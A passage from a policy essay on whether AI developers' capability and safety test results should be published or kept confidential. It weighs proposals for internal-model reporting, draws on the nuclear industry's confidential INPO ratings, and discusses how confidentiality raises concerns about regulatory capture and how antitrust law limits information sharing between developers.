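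The process works only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get access to a model that has it. The coordinator must also give defenders enough detail to act, which is hard to do without alerting rivals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could order tests of similar models to see whether a capability is widespread. A rival that received such an order would learn that someone had probably found the capability, and that could be enough to start a search, as with the rumour about the mathematics problem. If every developer ran the same tests on a fixed schedule, no single request would reveal a discovery.

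The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. At the time, a 2023 executive order required some reports on model tests, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the US government has since rescinded it. O'Brien and colleagues had already considered the order too weak and asked Congress for a permanent system.

### Reports on models used inside the company

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues, first drafted in April 2026, covers models that developers use for important internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. It includes models that are also sold, because a released model can still do damage through its access to the developer's systems.

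Developers would first list the models doing such work. They would then report what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Developers would update the report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

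Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might race if it saw a rival suddenly devote more computing power to internal AI research. They suggest sharing figures on this computing use only with regulators or with evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. In their impact statement, they also acknowledge that transparency about AI research in general could intensify racing, but they consider the risk minimal because regulators and third parties would oversee safety practices more effectively.

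That reason is weak under current law. Better oversight can only stop a rival from cutting safety to speed up, not from speeding up at all, and even that requires an overseer with the power to impose standards. California and New York can punish developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but developers write those frameworks and can change them as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's top category, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

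The reason would be stronger if California adopted the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would then set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California does not currently require developers to undergo audits and that new state laws usually take effect the following January.

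The proposal's split between public and private reports is the better protection against racing, but Charnock and colleagues let developers decide what goes in each. They would prioritise four disclosures, which they describe as posing minimal risk to companies. Yet one of the four is how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and this could show rivals how large a developer's hidden lead is. Regulators should receive this comparison, but publishing it before there is any agreement on restraint could be dangerous.

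A confidential report also needs checking. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider had access to its models. They cite a METR assessment, published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator with access to several developers' models can compare the developers without showing any of them the comparison.

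### The cases for publication and for caution

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center housed the team that became METR, argued for publication in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He thought publishing test results would reduce risk significantly, even though it might attract more investment in AI. Society can prepare better if more people understand what AI systems can do. Withholding results may also only postpone the investment, so that capabilities jump suddenly once people notice what existing models make possible.

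The 2025 California report adds that publication can make developers more accountable and help legislators write better rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, because the science of testing AI is still immature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 follows this approach. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Published reports help with this problem more widely than confidential ones, because researchers and other governments can use them too.

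In a 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom made the case for caution. He considered openness about safety measures and developers' goals probably beneficial, but argued that openness about source code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as the most powerful systems arrive. The leader might then be unable to win while using any safety method that takes time or limits performance. The argument is stronger for code and methods than for capabilities, because code and methods directly help a rival catch up.

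As with coarse reports, the case for publication is strongest for models already on sale and weakest for unreleased ones, which call for the most caution. But developers need evidence about unreleased models to verify a slowdown, so an evaluator could read each developer's full results and tell the others only whether that developer had stayed within an agreed limit.

### Confidential ratings in the nuclear industry

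American nuclear companies use a similar arrangement. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant about every two years and rates it from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings.

The companies still learn how their peers have done. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes annual meetings where chief executives hear one another's results, which embarrasses those with poor ratings. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains that the nuclear industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings in setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even though the public never learns the plant's rating.

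In the two-developer example, a small penalty keeps evenly matched developers from abandoning the test. A similar insurance charge could serve as that penalty. An insurer could impose it after reading a confidential safety rating, without revealing which developer was ahead.

INPO rates how safely a nuclear plant operates, and a colleague's good rating puts pressure on an executive to be more careful. Learning that a rival has a more capable model could make an AI developer less careful. The precedent therefore supports sharing safety ratings among AI developers, but offers little support for sharing capability ratings.

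Nuclear companies also had less to lose by helping one another. Most sold electricity in separate areas, and an accident at one plant could have led the government to close every plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one might profit from a rival's minor accident. Insurers would also find AI risk harder to price, because they have no record of catastrophic losses to work from.

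INPO's confidential pressure also depended on a regulator that could close plants. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

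### What confidentiality costs

When only officials can read a report, the public can't judge whether they responded well. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such information. California will instead produce an annual summary of AI incidents without naming the companies. With so few companies covered, a summary detailed enough to show how the state responded may also make it easy to guess which company was involved.

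Confidentiality also makes it harder to notice if an overseer has become too close to the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its oversight office, which gives the office a steady income. Because the charge is compulsory, a developer can't threaten to withdraw its money. The shortage of experts may be a bigger problem than funding. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves show that regulators and developers recruit from the same small group, though they are not evidence of capture. Publishing the evaluator's methods, its funding and a list of what it had withheld would let outsiders check for favouritism without seeing capability scores.

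The risk of leaks grows as more offices share a report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could help a state with few experts, but it would also give more people access to the reports. States could reduce this risk by sharing warnings and safeguards widely while keeping capability results in the office that first received them.

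Competition law also makes it harder for developers to share information directly. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to exchange test results partly because they did not know whether doing so would break antitrust rules. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its effect on competition, so warning a rival about a security flaw is easier to defend than sharing a release schedule. An agreement to slow development is legally riskier than either, because courts generally treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal.

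Until 2023, guidance from the US Justice Department gave some protection to information exchanges run by a third party. To qualify, an exchange had to use data that was more than three months old and combined so that nobody could identify individual companies. At least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than 25 percent of the data. The department wrote the guidance for health care, but other industries relied on it. A group of three or four leading AI developers would not have qualified even before the department withdrew the guidance, and data more than three months old would do little to verify a pause. Mandatory reports to a government avoid much of this problem, because obeying a reporting law does not require developers to make an agreement with one another.
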